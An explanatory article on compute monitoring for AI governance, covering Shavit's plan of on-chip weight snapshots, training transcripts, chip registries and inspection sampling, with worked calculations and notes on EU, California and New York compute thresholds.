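# Compute monitoring of AI training runs and the minimum trusted hardware it needs

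## What compute monitoring is meant to prove

Compute monitoring is a proposed way to enforce rules on artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware. An inspector would examine the chips that train AI models, and records of what they computed, to determine whether anyone has carried out a large training run that breaks agreed rules. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out the best-known plan, in which chips log occasional traces of their work, developers keep a record of each training run, and governments track who owns which chips. Much of the necessary technology does not exist yet. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, and it is a good example of what a monitor would have to detect.

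### Training runs and their size

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine what text it produces in response to other text. The weights start out random. Developers then feed the model text in batches, cut into tokens (words or parts of words). After each batch, the software calculates how to change each weight to improve the model's guesses at the next token, and shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. Each such update is called a gradient step. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. It reports training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.5 million that doubled to 3 million midway, which comes to more than 600,000 steps. Developers occasionally save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they can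 resume training after a failure.

The usual measure of a run is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP. A common approximation multiplies the number of weights N by the number of tokens D and by six:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the sum of about two operations per weight and token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the software calculates the corrections. For Chinchilla, the formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the paper's budget of 5.76 × 10²³. DeepMind used Google's own chips, but Shavit converts the figure to 6,670 days of work for one Nvidia H100, a common data-center AI chip, or a year of work for 19 of them.

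That is small by present standards. A model with a trillion weights, trained in Chinchilla's proportions, would take about 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year, or 16,000 for three months, if every chip ran at full speed throughout, which no real run achieves. By early 2025 the largest projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025).

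Developers use so many chips for memory as well as speed. Chinchilla's weights alone fill about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while an H100 holds 80, and training requires storing several more numbers for each weight. Developers therefore split the weights into shards and put one on each chip. The chips have to exchange results at every step, so they need very fast links, which gaming cards lack. This helps a monitor because large runs leave a large physical footprint and each chip in the run holds an up-to-date piece of the model.

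Training FLOP are an imperfect measure of a model's capability, though. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many weights but saw far less text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%, yet a rule based only on total compute would treat them the same. Hoffmann and colleagues' result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per weight. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now often go far past that ratio, because a small model trained for longer costs less to run.

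### Prover and Verifier

Writers on compute monitoring borrow the terms Prover and Verifier from computer security. The Prover owns the chips and wants to show that it followed the rules, and the Verifier checks its claims. Shavit assumes that the Prover is a *covert adversary*, which may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it expects to keep looking compliant. Under this assumption, monitoring only has to make cheating visible, without making it impossible. A Prover that turns inspectors away no longer looks compliant, much like a company that refuses an audit. How to respond is a question of enforcement, and monitoring is not meant to handle a state that is willing to break an agreement openly.

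In the domestic case, a government oversees companies on its own territory. It can fine or prosecute them, and can order them to keep records, as it already does with banks. The international case is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. In this case, the Prover may have the help of a state's hacking services. It may compel several firms to contribute chips to one secret run, or press a chipmaker to build in a way to turn off the logging. It also will not let a rival inspect its model weights, because the rival would like to steal them.

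States might still accept such checks for what they get in return. Shavit gives the example of the American export controls of October 2022, which keep advanced chips from China partly because of concerns about weapons and human rights abuses. If the two governments could agree on permitted uses and verify compliance, some of those restrictions might become unnecessary.

### What the rules might cover

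Shavit lists several properties of a training run that a Verifier could establish. Each calls for different evidence.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the Verifier has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | No run above 10²⁶ FLOP without approval | Size of the model and number of tokens |
| Type of data | No software for cyberattacks in the training text | The data, or the results of tests on it |
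| Training method | A cap on the share of steps that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Settings and training code |
| Measured capability | No score above an agreed level on a given test | The finished weights, and a way to run the test |

Negotiators could combine these, for instance by capping test scores only for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Baker and colleagues add rules that require regular safety tests, public disclosure of large models, or a halt while a model poses unmanageable risks. The technical problem is much the same for all these rules. The Verifier must find out which models, data and code the Prover actually used, and can then run whatever test the rule requires.

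Baker and colleagues argue that it would not be enough for a government to test the AI products that companies sell, because such tests miss unreleased models, a dishonest developer may recognize the tester and rig the answers, and a model's behavior reveals little about how it was trained.

Baker and colleagues limit monitoring to "large-scale" activity, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. That scope includes a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but may not include a rule about all of it, because a developer could break that rule with very little compute. Shavit deliberately excludes small runs, arguing that policing them would mean surveillance of people's personal computers. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can also copy the weights without a chip monitor detecting it.

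Choosing the thresholds is a separate and unsolved problem. A Verifier might prove that a run stayed below some number of FLOP and still know little about whether the model is dangerous. Chips and algorithms also improve, so the same capability takes less computing each year. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement can hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely. They see the purpose of verification as monitoring development near the frontier, so that others have time to prepare defenses.

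### Correct, compliant, complete

Nuclear inspection is the obvious precedent. The same types of centrifuge make reactor fuel and bomb material, depending on how they are configured and how long they run. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks which of the two a country is making. Shavit takes this as a sign that rivals can verify a technology with both peaceful and military uses. Nuclear inspectors can test a sample, because bomb-grade uranium differs physically from reactor fuel, but Shavit sees "no easily-observable difference" between a beneficial training run and a harmful one. Both use the same chips and electricity, and only the code and data need differ. The evidence therefore has to come from records of the computation, which the Prover keeps.

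The practice of declaring first and checking afterward does carry over. In the scheme Baker and colleagues adapted from an IAEA framework, the Prover confidentially reports which computing clusters it owns and what it used them for, and the Verifier examines the report. There are then three different claims to check. Suppose a rule forbids any run above 10²⁵ FLOP that includes biological sequence data, and a laboratory declares one run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on ordinary web text.

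- **Correct:** the run took place as described. The claim is false if the laboratory mixed in sequence data and left it out of the report.
- **Compliant:** the run, as described, obeys the rule. An honest laboratory can fail here too, for example by listing the sequence data openly and hoping that nobody notices.
- **Complete:** the laboratory carried out no other large run. The claim is false if chips that were supposedly idle were training a second model, or if the laboratory owns a cluster that it never reported.

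If all three hold, no large run can have broken the rule. But a Prover that cheats needs to defeat only one of them and will pick the one where detection is least likely, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. Small violations can also add up. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a Prover might hide 6 × 10²⁵ in the spare time of its declared chips and another 6 × 10²⁵ in a secret cluster. Each part is under the limit, but together they total 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

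Completeness is the only one of these claims that something did not happen. Papers in this literature try to verify it by accounting for chip time until too little remains for a violation. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If the Verifier has matched 95% of that to declared work, the remainder is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too little to break a limit of 10²⁶ but enough to break one of 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues chose to count chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up hardly any physical space.

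### The laws in force

Several laws already use compute thresholds, but as of December 2026 they rely on developers' own reports, not on chip monitoring. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, and the European Commission's *Article 52* lets the Commission designate an unreported model if it learns of one. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold in the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026).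 Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Proposals to track exported chips concern where a chip is, not what it computes. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered.

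### Hashes, signatures and firmware

To go beyond self-reporting, a declaration has to bind the Prover without revealing its secrets. One ordinary computer security tool that helps with this is a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing.

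Suppose that a laboratory hashes its training data on March 1 and gives the inspector the resulting 64-character string. This string is a *hash commitment*, and the inspector cannot read the data from it. In June the two sides load the data onto a computer that both of them trust, and the inspector hashes it again. If the laboratory has removed even one forbidden document since March, the strings will not match. The inspector could still identify guessable data. For example, an inspector who suspects that a file contains only "hello" can hash that word and compare the strings. To prevent this, the laboratory adds a long random number to the data before hashing and keeps the number secret until the check.

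A *digital signature* shows which device signed a message and that the message has not changed since. The device computes the signature from the message and a secret number, its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *Firmware* is the low-level software that controls a chip's hardware from the moment it powers up. A manufacturer can build a chip so that it runs only firmware with the manufacturer's signature. Shavit notes that Nvidia once used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics processors. Signature checks could also keep a chip from running without firmware that logs its activity, and the chip could sign each log entry.

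None of this makes a declaration true. The laboratory may have hashed the wrong data on March 1, and the commitment would fix that false record as firmly as an honest one. Evidence of what was computed has to come from the chip that did the work, so Shavit wants the firmware to hash the weights in the chip's memory at random moments. But the chip is in the Prover's building. According to Shavit, hardware security specialists generally accept that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's signing and firmware checks, and the same worry applies to trusted execution environments, the parts of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Shavit's plan therefore also has inspectors examine a sample of the chips for signs of tampering.

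## The monitoring plan of "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?"

Shavit's plan has three parts. On the chip, firmware occasionally takes a *weight snapshot*, a copy of the part of a model in the chip's memory at a random moment, or a hash of that copy. At the data center, the developer keeps a *training transcript* for every model it trains, a record of the settings, the data in the order they were used, and checkpoints saved during training. In the supply chain, governments track AI chips from the few factories that make them to their owners, so that inspectors know which chips exist and can ask to see some of them.

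These measures depend on each other. A snapshot proves little until someone can link it to a particular run, the transcript is only the developer's own account, and a list of chips doesn't show what they computed. Together, the measures support an argument with five premises.

1. Anyone who carries out a large run has to use chips that the Verifier knows about. If a Prover can train on unregistered chips, the Verifier ends up with honest records of the wrong machines.
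2. Those chips log weight snapshots at random times. Without the logs, inspectors could still count the chips, but they would have only the Prover's word for what the chips did.
3. A Prover cannot hide the logs of every chip in a run, because inspectors will physically examine at least one of them. Without inspections, the Prover could simply leave the incriminating snapshots out of its report.
4. For each snapshot, the Prover has to produce an authentic transcript, meaning one that describes the run that really led to those weights. If it can pass off a false one, the Verifier learns that some run took place but may record a forbidden run as a permitted one.
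5. An authentic transcript shows whether the run kept the rule. This fails if the rule concerns something that nobody can test from the data, code and weights. The Verifier would then know exactly what the Prover did and still be unable to judge it.

The plan uses known chips, logging and inspections to show that a declaration is complete. It uses authentic transcripts to show that the declaration is correct, and tests their contents to establish whether the run was compliant. If every premise holds, a Prover that cooperates with the procedure is highly likely, but not certain, to be caught after a large forbidden run.

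Some parts of the plan are closer to ready for use than others. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 proposed mechanisms and classed physical inspection as deployable now. Ansari rated the combination of on-chip snapshots and transcript checks two grades lower, as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that a registry of transcripts would take less than a year to develop, and that logging on individual chips would take one to five years.

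### Taking a weight snapshot

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is too many to log in full. But the weights in memory are always current, so even infrequent snapshots of them capture the result of all the training so far.

At a random moment, the firmware triggers an *interrupt*, a signal that makes a processor put its current work aside and run other code first. The firmware freezes the training computation so that the weights do not change while it reads them. It then computes a hash of the memory region that holds the weights and lets training continue.

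The Prover must not be able to alter the hash before it reaches the Verifier. The chip can keep the hash in protected long-term storage for an inspector to read later, or sign it and send it to a server that the Verifier trusts. Storing one 32-byte hash a day for five years takes only about 58 kilobytes. Sending hashes to a server gives the Verifier evidence sooner, but it requires a connection out of the data center, and a missing message could mean either that the connection failed or that someone suppressed the record.

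The Prover keeps the full copy of the weights, which the Verifier will need because repeating a stretch of training rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Chips may add up long sums in a different order and so round them differently. The recomputed weights are very close to the originals, but their hash is completely different. The Verifier therefore first confirms that the Prover's copy has the logged hash, then compares it with the recomputed weights, allowing for small differences. Both steps can take place on a neutral cluster that the two sides trust, so the weights stay secret. If the Prover has lost the copy, the Verifier can learn little more from the hash than that the chip took a snapshot.

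The timing has to be unpredictable. A Prover that knew it in advance could arrange for something harmless to be in memory at that moment, and the log would look perfect while recording nothing of the real run. Random timing also makes the amount of evidence proportional to the amount of computing. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, whatever it is doing. A run that occupies 100,000 chip-days then leaves about 10,000 snapshots, whether the Prover uses 1,000 chips for 100 days or 10,000 chips for ten. For one chip that works on the run for t days, the probability of at least one snapshot is

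P = 1 − e^(−t/10)

The chance of a log entry is about 10% after one day, 63% after ten days and 95% after thirty. Small runs will often not be logged, but the plan is aimed only at large ones.

The more recent *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a live test with random timing. A host computer puts a known block of data in the chip's memory, sends the chip fresh random numbers at random intervals, and checks that the chip returns the right hash within the expected time. The challenges are occasional because continuous measurement uses power and computing time, and this way the chip can carry on with other work. The test measures how the chip is using its memory but, unlike a weight snapshot, does not produce a lasting record of the model.

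A snapshot from one chip covers only that chip's share of the weights, perhaps less than a hundredth of the model, but this is enough to tell one run from another. The starting weights are random and every later change depends on the data and settings, so two separate runs will practically never produce the same billions of numbers by chance.

The shares also depend on each other, because the chips exchange results at every step. Nobody can replay the training of one share without replaying the training of the whole model, so a Verifier with a single share can test a transcript of the entire run against it. A match is strong evidence only if a Prover cannot invent a false history that leads to the same weights. Ruling out such histories is the central difficulty in verifying transcripts.

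### What the chip has to be able to do

Shavit assumes that the chip has several hardware functions. Some protect the log from the chip's owner, and others are needed to take the snapshot.

| Function | Its use in the plan |
|---|---|
| Fixed identity | Ties each log to one chip on the register |
| Signed firmware | Prevents the chip from running firmware that does not log |
| Protection against reverting to old firmware | Prevents the owner from going back to a version without logging or with a known flaw |
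| Attestation | Gives the Verifier a signed statement of the chip's identity and the firmware it is running |
| Signing keys | Allow the chip to sign its logs and attestations, while the owner cannot read the keys |
| Interrupts | Allow the firmware to stop other work at a random moment |
| Memory reading | Gives the firmware access to the weights |
| Code execution | Allows the firmware to run the code that hashes and records them |
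| Protected storage | Keeps the hashes when the power is off and stops the owner from changing or deleting them |

Many processors have functions like these, but the plan needs versions that are secure against the chip's owner, which AI chips may or may not have. If one function fails, the others can become ineffective. For example, if a Prover obtained a chip's signing key, a valid signature would no longer show that a log entry came from that chip.

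An ordinary processor in the same server, called the host, normally controls an AI chip and loads programs and data onto it. If the chip lacks some of the required functions, Shavit's fallback is to pair it with a specific host that has them. The Verifier then has to trust the host as well. The pairing must also be hard to undo, because the first host's log would not include work the chip did for another host.

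Baker and colleagues describe two further safeguards in their version of on-chip monitoring. One is a protected count of the records a chip has made. If the count is twelve and the Prover presents eleven, the Verifier knows that one is missing. They also suggest a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip operates without properly signed firmware. This is meant to catch a chip that runs the right firmware only when someone checks.

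### Problems with logging

The weights are hard to find in memory because, during training, it also holds data, intermediate results and the numbers used to calculate corrections, and nothing in the hardware marks which are which. The firmware could copy the entire memory, but the copies would be several times larger than copies of the weights alone, and someone would still have to locate the weights in them. Baker and colleagues would require the Prover to declare, when it loads a program, which memory locations will hold the weights and which will hold the data.

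The chip's system software would then check this declaration against the code and the movement of data. For example, when many copies of a model train in parallel, the chips combine their results at every step, and the declared weights should be involved in that exchange. "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" lists doing this check reliably when a Prover has deliberately disguised its weights as an open research problem.

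Some snapshots will contain no weights, because AI chips can also run climate simulations or model molecules. No training transcript can explain such a snapshot. If the Verifier accepts without evidence that the chip was running a simulation, a Prover can use the same excuse to hide a forbidden run, but if the Verifier always rejects that explanation, scientists cannot use the chips for simulations. Baker and colleagues propose a scheme in which the Verifier could rerun part of a declared job and check whether the results match values the chip logged. They consider this workable for other kinds of computing as well as for AI.

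A chip that serves a finished model to customers is an easier case. The weights in its memory stay the same, and the Prover can point to the transcript of the run that produced them. But a company that downloaded its model from another developer may not have that transcript and would have to get the evidence from the developer.

Any chips that the parties exempt from logging create another gap, so the exemptions have to stay small. One thousand exempt H100s running at full speed would pass the threshold in the EU's AI Act in about four months. Exempt chips could also join a cluster of chips that do log, so Baker and colleagues suggest that compliant chips check whether every other chip in their cluster is running the required firmware.

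Chips sold before the rules take effect pose the same problem on a larger scale. A firmware update could add logging to some of them, and Scher and Thiergart think this is probably worth trying even though existing chips are less secure. The rest would have to stay on the register without logs until they wear out or newer chips make them uneconomical. That could take a while. Ansari cites an estimate that a related mechanism, on-chip counting of operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips.

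The plan is most vulnerable if the chipmaker colludes with the Prover. The chipmaker normally holds the keys that approve firmware, and it decides what goes into the chip. With its help, a chip could falsely attest that it was running the logging firmware. An inspector could then no longer rely on the chip's identity, attestations or log, and might see nothing unusual from the outside. The risk is greatest in the international case, where the chipmaker may answer to the government under inspection.

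Shavit mentions one possible remedy, which is to use open-source designs for the security component so that outsiders can look for flaws. Baker and colleagues point out that the Verifier would still have to confirm that the component in the finished chip is a working part of it and not a decoy. They propose taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer and scanning them under a microscope. They would also stop a maker that the Verifier does not trust from approving firmware. All this would be slow and expensive, and chip companies would have to disclose designs they now keep secret.

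The plan detects a forbidden run only after at least part of the training has taken place, so the model may already exist when inspectors find the evidence. It also does not monitor consumer devices, so it would miss a large run if developers learned to train competitive models on them. Spreading a run across several data centers would not hide it in the same way, because registered chips keep logging wherever they are.

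### What an inspector checks

A chip inspection checks whether the Prover's report matches the hardware. The inspector confirms that the Prover has the chip and that its identity matches the register. If the Prover cannot produce the chip, it may be in use in a secret cluster. The inspector also looks for signs of tampering, verifies the firmware, and compares the hashes in the chip's storage with those the Prover reported. A hash on the chip but missing from the report is evidence of hidden work.

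The Prover must submit its report before it learns which chips the inspectors will choose. Otherwise, it could report honestly only on those chips.

Because inspectors look for tampering, the chip's protections can be breakable as long as breaking them leaves traces. Ansari argues for this standard, *tamper evidence*, and compares it to IAEA inspections of nuclear sites. Ansari's favorable rating applies to ordinary site visits, which take a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. The top level of one auditing framework Ansari describes includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware, but its developers do not consider that level feasible yet. A covert adversary with a state's resources is more likely to require these stricter inspections.

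### One run from start to inspection

The laboratory in the earlier example declares a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on ordinary web text, under a rule against biological sequence data in any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. If it uses 8,000 of its 20,000 registered H100s to train a model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, the run takes about 109 days at 40% of the chips' top speed. If one copy of the model, with everything that training requires, fits on 125 chips, then 64 copies train in parallel and each chip holds 4 billion weights.

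Before training starts, the laboratory starts a transcript that records the random starting weights, the code and settings, and the order of the data. It adds checkpoints during the run. Each chip takes a snapshot of its weights every ten days on average. The chip's firmware interrupts the work, hashes 8 gigabytes of weights, stores the 32-byte result and lets the chip continue. The laboratory saves the full copy of the weights. By the end of the run, the 8,000 chips have logged about 87,000 hashes, and the copies take up about 700 terabytes.

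Snapshots slow the training run because a chip somewhere in the cluster stops for one about every 108 seconds, and the others soon have to wait for it. The run takes about 1% longer if each stop lasts one second and about 9% longer if each lasts ten, so a large cluster needs either very quick snapshots or less frequent ones.

The laboratory then reports its hashes, each with a hash of the transcript that explains it. Inspectors pick ten of the 20,000 chips at random, which gives them a better than 99% chance of picking at least one that took part in the run. They find about eleven hashes on such a chip and match them to the report. The two sides then use a neutral cluster to replay short stretches of the transcript, compare the results with the saved weights, and search the training data for biological sequences. All these checks will agree with the laboratory's declaration if it is true.

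Suppose the laboratory did mix in sequence data. If it hands over the real transcript, the inspectors will find the violation when they search the data. If it reports that the 8,000 chips were idle, they will find eleven hashes on a chip that should have none. If it submits a false transcript that lists only web text, replaying the steps with that data should produce different weights, but Shavit left the design of a provably secure and efficient test to future research. If it trained the model on 8,000 chips missing from the register, the inspectors would sample only other chips, and every chip they examined could pass.

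## Counting the chips and choosing which to inspect

Under Shavit's plan, inspectors examine only a sample of the world's AI chips, since nobody could examine them all each month. A large run uses many chips, most of which will have logged a weight snapshot, and inspectors need to find only one that did. The number of chips they have to examine depends mainly on the share of the Prover's chips that the run uses.

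### Deriving the number of inspections

The example in this table is a stretch of training as large as the whole Chinchilla run, done on H100s whose owner has 1,000 of them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | FLOP in the stretch of training that inspectors want to catch | 5.76 × 10²³ |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform per day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| T | Length of that stretch in days | 30 |
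| Tₘ | Days in each monitoring period | 30 |
| C | Number of chips the Prover owns | 1,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| p | Probability of detection that the Verifier wants | 0.9 |
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | unknown |

If the chips work at full speed, the run needs H/(aT) of them, or 222 in the example. They make up a share H/(aTC) of the Prover's stock, which is 22.2%. A few of them will have no snapshot to show. The probability that a chip logs at least one in a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ), or 95.0%. One inspection of a randomly chosen chip therefore finds evidence with probability

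q = (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))

which is 21.1% here. It finds nothing with probability 1 − q, and s inspections all find nothing with probability (1 − q)^s. If the run lasts for several monitoring periods, the inspectors draw a fresh sample in each, T/Tₘ times in all, and the probability that they miss it every time is (1 − q)^(s·T/Tₘ). The Verifier wants this to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the formula in the paper:

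s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × Tₘ/T

In the example, s must be at least ln(0.1)/ln(0.789), or 9.7, so inspectors have to examine ten chips a month, or about 118 a year before rounding up. Shavit's table gives 132 for the same case, which matches the result of a common shortcut, replacing ln(1 − q) with −q. The shortcut is accurate only when q is small. At 21% it overstates the number of chips to inspect by about 12%, and for larger stocks the difference disappears. The last inequality in the derivation in the paper's appendix is also reversed, as if s were a maximum.

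### Which runs the formula covers

Suppose a rule forbids runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a chip logged a snapshot when a run had reached 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That snapshot doesn't prove a violation, because the laboratory could have stopped the run right afterward. Only snapshots taken after the run crosses the threshold are evidence of a violation, and a run that barely crosses it leaves very few. The guarantee therefore applies to runs of at least 2H, where H is the threshold. These runs use at least another H of compute after crossing it, and the H in the formula refers to this second part.

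So the 118 inspections would catch a run twice the size of Chinchilla with 90% probability. To catch Chinchilla itself with the same probability, the Verifier would have to halve H and make about 250 inspections a year. Shavit adds that missing a violation of less than double the limit may not matter much, because a model's prediction errors shrink only slowly as compute grows. That is reasonable if the limit is a rough proxy for danger, but it would be less reassuring to a government that had kept to the limit while its rival trained a model with 1.9 times that much compute. A Verifier that wants to stop a run before it crosses the limit can set H to a fraction of the limit and inspect chips continually.

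The formula is conservative because it assumes that chips run at full speed. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of a chip's top speed, so they need more chips, and each inspection is more likely to pick one of them. At 40%, the run in the example would occupy 556 of the 1,000 chips, and a little over three inspections a month would be enough instead of 9.7.

A Prover might try to hide by training on fewer chips for longer. If it uses 22 chips for 300 days instead of 222 for 30, each inspection is only a tenth as likely to catch the run, but there are ten times as many rounds of inspection, so the probability of detection in the example falls only from 90% to about 87%. Shavit finds a reduction of less than 5% across a wide range of cases, even for runs that take 100 times as long. The Prover also has to wait most of a year for its model.

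The opposite approach, using so many chips that most finish before they log anything, makes the run easier to detect, because it still leaves about 667 snapshots on average but spreads them over more chips. If the Prover trained on all 1,000 chips for just under a week, about half would hold a snapshot, and the same monthly sample would detect the run with more than 99% probability.

Splitting a run among several owners is more of a problem. If 20 companies each contributed 11 of their 1,000 chips, an inspector who audited one company would be looking for about 1% of its stock, not 22%. Such splitting is most likely in the international case. Shavit proposes that an international Verifier treat all Provers as one owner and sample from the world's entire stock.

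### Inspecting the world's chips

Sampling from all the chips in the world is practical only for the largest runs. The figures below are for a stock of 10 million H100s, with the other values as before.

| Size of run, H (FLOP) | Chips in a 30-day run | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 222 | 1,330,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,860 | 76,400 |
| 10²⁶ | 38,600 | 7,600 |
| 10²⁷ | 386,000 | 750 |

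When the run uses a small share of the stock, the formula gives a number of inspections equal to about 2.4 times the number of runs of size H that all the chips together could perform in a year at full speed. Ten million H100s could perform about 3,150 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives roughly 7,600 inspections. Raising the threshold tenfold cuts the number of inspections to a tenth, while doubling the stock or the speed of the chips doubles it.

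Shavit estimated how many inspectors it would take to detect a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere on Earth within 30 days of its end. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculated that roughly 232,000 inspections a year would be needed. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

This favorable comparison assumes, without measurements, that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four full inspections per working day. At 100 chips a year, the agency would need 2,320 inspectors. The estimate also leaves out the people who would replay training transcripts and keep the register of chips. Shavit suggests that owners could remove any storage with sensitive data from the selected servers and ship them to a central site, which would save inspectors travel and keep them out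 of the data center.

The stock of ten million chips was also a projection, more than five times the number in the world in 2022. A Verifier would need a current count, preferably in units of computing power, since newer chips perform many more operations per day. The estimate of 232 inspectors already allows for the equivalent of 30 million H100s. A stock twice that size would require 464 inspectors at a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only about 46 at 10²⁶. The inspectorate therefore has to keep growing with the stock of chips unless the threshold rises too.

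### What a clean sample proves

The same arithmetic answers a more general question. If inspectors check n randomly chosen items and find nothing wrong, how many of the remaining items could still be in violation? Let v be the violating share. The probability that n checks all come back clean is (1 − v)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for v gives

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean checks, the Verifier can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the items are in violation. After 3,000, the bound is 0.1%. The items can be chips, recorded computations or samples of network traffic.

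"95% confidence" means that if the violating share were above the bound, the checks would find at least one violation at least 95% of the time. It does not mean the share has a 95% chance of being below the bound, so a Verifier with good intelligence about a secret program should not drop its suspicions because of 300 clean checks.

Even 1% of 10 million H100s is 100,000 chips, enough to pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. After 7,600 clean checks, the bound is about 0.04%, or 3,900 chips, which would take most of a year to do the same run.

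The rule fails if the sample is not random. Inspectors might visit only the buildings that the Prover offers, or announce their visit early enough for someone to move incriminating hardware. Their 300 clean checks would then cover only the chips that the Prover was willing to show. The Prover could also bias the sample by declaring a selected chip broken and offering another, so inspectors have to count an unavailable chip as a failed check until the Prover accounts for it.

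The bound also depends on how reliable each inspection is. If an inspection recognizes a violating chip only half the time, the bound doubles to 6/n. The snapshot term in the inspection formula makes the same kind of correction for the 5% of chips in the run that have logged nothing. If some chips are ten times as fast as others, limiting the share of chips in violation doesn't equally limit their share of the computing, so the Verifier should pick fast chips more often.

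The most serious failure is an incomplete list of chips. C in the formula includes only the chips the Verifier knows about, so even if all 10 million passed inspection, the Verifier would not learn of 50,000 others in an unmarked warehouse.

### From the factory to the data center

Shavit proposes starting the list at the factories, where chips are hardest to hide. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with features of 14 nanometers or smaller, the kind that efficient AI training requires. Monitors could count the chips these factories make, for instance with continuous video of key machines, much as nuclear inspectors watch fuel production. Countries could also look for secret factories by tracking who buys lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and which any such factory would need.

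A factory produces wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. Other companies then cut up the wafers and package the chips, in plants that are more numerous and harder to watch than the factories. Each company in this chain would therefore sign for what it received and what it passed on. If chips went missing, the last recorded holder would have to answer for them. When a finished chip reached its owner, the consortium of governments running the scheme would enter the chip's identity number and the owner's name in a *chip-owner directory*, and owners would report every later resale or loss. If one owner reported that many chips had burned beyond recognition, the consortium would investigate.

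Most buyers are data-center operators, which already track expensive equipment. Shavit would exempt the few individuals who buy such chips, as long as their share stays small.

Random inspections show whether listed chips are where the owner says they are, so they can catch a company that registers 10,000 chips and then secretly sells 2,000. They cannot find chips that were never listed, so the Verifier also has to compare the number of chips that factories made with the number in the directory.

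That comparison has to be very accurate. About 3,200 H100s, or 0.03% of a stock of 10 million, can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at full speed. To rule out a secret run of that size by counting alone, the directory would have to account for at least 99.97% of all chips ever made and still working. Lost paperwork, unreported breakdowns and mistyped serial numbers could together leave more than 0.03% unaccounted for.

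Chips made before the directory existed make this harder. In 2023, Shavit wrote that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable even to locate many of them. The system cannot detect training runs small enough to be done entirely on these chips. The maximum size of such runs will fall as the chips go out of use, but only if their replacements are added to the directory.

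Inspectors could also look for data centers, which use a lot of power and cooling. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable because several small sites can cooperate on one training run, covert sites may be difficult to spot, and the chip supply chain has few participants. They would still monitor data centers as a supplement. They also think export controls help, because concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must participate.

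### Smuggled and undeclared chips

American export controls already test how well governments can track AI chips after a sale. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, took part in smuggling Nvidia products to China. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed facilitated such diversion. The company has denied wrongdoing.

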